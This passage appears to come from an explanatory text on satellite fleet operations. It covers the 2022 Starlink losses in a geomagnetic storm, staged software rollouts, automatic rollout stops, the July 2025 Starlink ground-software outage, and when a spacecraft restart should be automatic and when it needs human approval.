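On 3 February SpaceX launched 49 Starlink satellites into an orbit whose lowest point was about 210 kilometres up. The company chose such low orbits so that air drag would quickly bring down any satellite that failed its first checks, according to its *Geomagnetic Storm and Recently Deployed Starlink Satellites* (2022). A geomagnetic storm then heated and thickened the upper atmosphere, and SpaceX put the satellites into a safe mode, flying them edge-on to reduce drag. According to the company's statement, quoted in the UK Space Agency's *Recently launched Starlink satellites hit by geomagnetic storm* (2022), drag then kept the satellites from leaving safe mode to climb. SpaceX lost 38 of the 49.

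The drag on a satellite is

D = ½ ρ v² C A

where ρ is the density of the air, v the satellite's speed, C a number that depends on its shape, and A the area it presents to the flow. Flying edge-on makes A small. To climb, a satellite needs more thrust than drag, and turning to fire its thruster may expose more area. Suppose its thrust is normally 1.4 times the drag in the climbing position. If the density rises by half, the ratio falls to 1.4 / 1.5 = 0.93, and the satellite sinks even with its engine running. Later studies of the storm put the global increase at about that level, with higher peaks in places. The analyst David Todd, in Seradata's *Solar/Geomagnetic storm knocks out 38 out of 49 Starlink satellites*, suggested that the satellites' electric thrusters may have been too weak for the extra drag.

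A spacecraft in safe mode can usually wait with little risk. Here, each hour of waiting took the satellites lower, into denser air, where they needed still more thrust to escape. SpaceX had to address the problem before launch, with a higher orbit, stronger engines or a delay. SpaceNews reported that US forecasters had expected only a minor to moderate storm, and someone would have had to take that forecast seriously to delay the launch. SpaceX now releases its satellites at about 300 kilometres, where the air is much thinner.

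Despite the losses, the low orbit served its purpose, because the satellites that could not climb burned up instead of becoming debris. But SpaceX had planned for single failures, and the storm disabled most of a batch at once.

### Releasing software in small batches

An update can disable a fleet in the same way, and operators may then have hundreds of satellites to restart. In the earlier staffing example, 100 satellites required 50 hours of work if each needed separate attention. OneWeb sends a change to a few satellites first to limit how many might need restarting.

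How many satellites to start with, and for how long, depends on how rare the fault is. If a new version has a probability q of failing on any one satellite on any one day, and the failures are independent, the chance of seeing at least one failure among n satellites in t days is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿᵗ

For a fault with q = 1 per cent:

| Trial | Chance of seeing the fault |
|---|---|
| 1 satellite for 1 day | 1% |
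| 1 satellite for a week | 7% |
| 10 satellites for a week | 51% |
| 50 satellites for a week | 97% |

A quick trial on one satellite therefore catches only gross errors. If the owner sent the same version to 650 satellites at once, six or seven would fail on the first day, and more each day after that.

A trial of this kind does not reveal faults that need special conditions to occur. An error that appears only during the season of long eclipses will go undetected in a test run in any other month. Errors in safe-mode settings, like those on Mars Global Surveyor and Hitomi, will also go undetected, because a healthy satellite does not use those settings. To find such an error, engineers have to run the new version in safe mode on a test satellite, or at least on a simulator.

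### Stopping a rollout and choosing who comes first

Software can safely stop a rollout by itself, because a pause does little harm and people can reverse it. To know when to stop, it needs a sign that satellites are failing from a shared cause. Suppose each of 650 satellites restarts once every 100 days on average, for unrelated reasons. The fleet would then average 6.5 restarts a day, or 0.27 an hour. Five or more in the same hour would happen by chance only about once in 12 years, so a ground system that detects five should freeze all updates and call an operator. The operator should decide whether to resume, after determining whether the update or something else, such as a solar storm, caused the restarts.

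A stop order reaches only satellites in contact. A satellite that has two command passes a day and has already started the new version may run it for 12 hours before anyone can intervene. Owners can reduce this risk by sending the new version in advance, checking that it arrived intact, and starting it with a separate command. ECSS requires that the ground be able to make that check. Going back to the stored older version is then quick, if that version can still read the data the new one has written.

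When restoring the fleet, operators should normally try the remedy first on a satellite they can do without, such as a spare. Satellites with the least time left come next, whether because their batteries are draining, they are losing height, or they have a dangerous conjunction and cannot move. Satellites whose absence leaves a gap in the service follow, and then the rest. If a satellite has only an hour of battery left and the trial on the spare takes three, someone has to decide whether to risk an untested remedy. A program can sort the list, but it should not decide whether to take that risk unless people have settled the rule beforehand.

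### The Starlink outage of July 2025

A fault in ground software can disrupt a fleet even when operators release software to the satellites carefully. On 24 July 2025, Starlink's internet service failed worldwide. Bloomberg's *SpaceX's Starlink Says Network Restored After Outage* (2025) reported that the network had roughly 8,000 satellites, and ISPreview's *Starlink Says Global Broadband Outage Caused by Internal Software Failure* (2025) reported that the outage affected every customer terminal. Most service returned after two and a half hours.

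Daily Maverick (2025) quotes Michael Nicolls of SpaceX, who blamed a "failure of key internal software services that operate the core network". Engadget's *Starlink outage* (2025) noted that this meant the satellites were not at fault. ThousandEyes, a company that sells network monitoring, gives a more detailed but second-hand explanation. Its *Starlink Outage Analysis* (2025) cites an industry report that SpaceX had told its resellers about a problem during a software upgrade of its ground computers.

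If that is right, a gradual release was as necessary for the ground computers as for the satellites. An owner could, for example, run the new version for one region and the old version for the others. This works only if the two versions are separate enough that a failure in one does not overload the other.

ThousandEyes also observed that connections came back at different times, which it thought was consistent with control software restarting and rebuilding routes across thousands of moving satellites. Such shared software may limit how fast a fleet can return to service, however quickly each satellite recovers. Still, two and a half hours is short compared with the 12 hours OneWeb needs on average when people have to recover a satellite. Engineers can reach a computer on the ground at any time, without waiting for a pass.

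### Automatic or approved

An automatic restart saves hours of service but may damage a spacecraft that a careful person would have left alone. Ignoring other costs, it is worth using if

extra risk of losing the spacecraft < hours of service saved / hours of service at stake

Suppose a satellite has five years, or 43,800 hours, of service left. If people need 12 hours to restore it and software needs ten minutes, an automatic restart saves about 11.8 hours of service. The automatic restart is then the better choice as long as it adds less than about a 1 in 3,700 chance of losing the satellite. It may even reduce the chance of loss, since people make mistakes too.

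Nearly all the value of the New Horizons mission lay in a few hours of the fly-by. Waiting nine hours for one exchange with the Earth would have lost almost all of it, so even a risky restart would have been justified. There was far less reason to hurry with SOHO. Using all 48 hours of safe mode would have delayed two days of observations, most of which it could have made later, whereas the hasty recovery led to the loss of months of observations.

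Automatic restart therefore suits familiar, usually temporary faults on spacecraft that return to a tested state and whose service is expensive to interrupt. It is the only choice if harm will occur before the ground can respond. Human approval is better if the cause is unknown, the readings contradict each other or the spacecraft is irreplaceable, provided that safe mode is stable. It is also better if many satellites fail together, because a remedy that is wrong for one will probably be wrong for all. An owner can combine the two by letting software restart a satellite once or twice and requiring a person's decision after that.

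Approval is useful only if the person approving has time to read the evidence and is willing to wait. SOHO stayed stable enough for several hours, and its operators had a written procedure and the telemetry they needed. An approval step requiring them to confirm that gyroscope A was spinning would have taken a few minutes.
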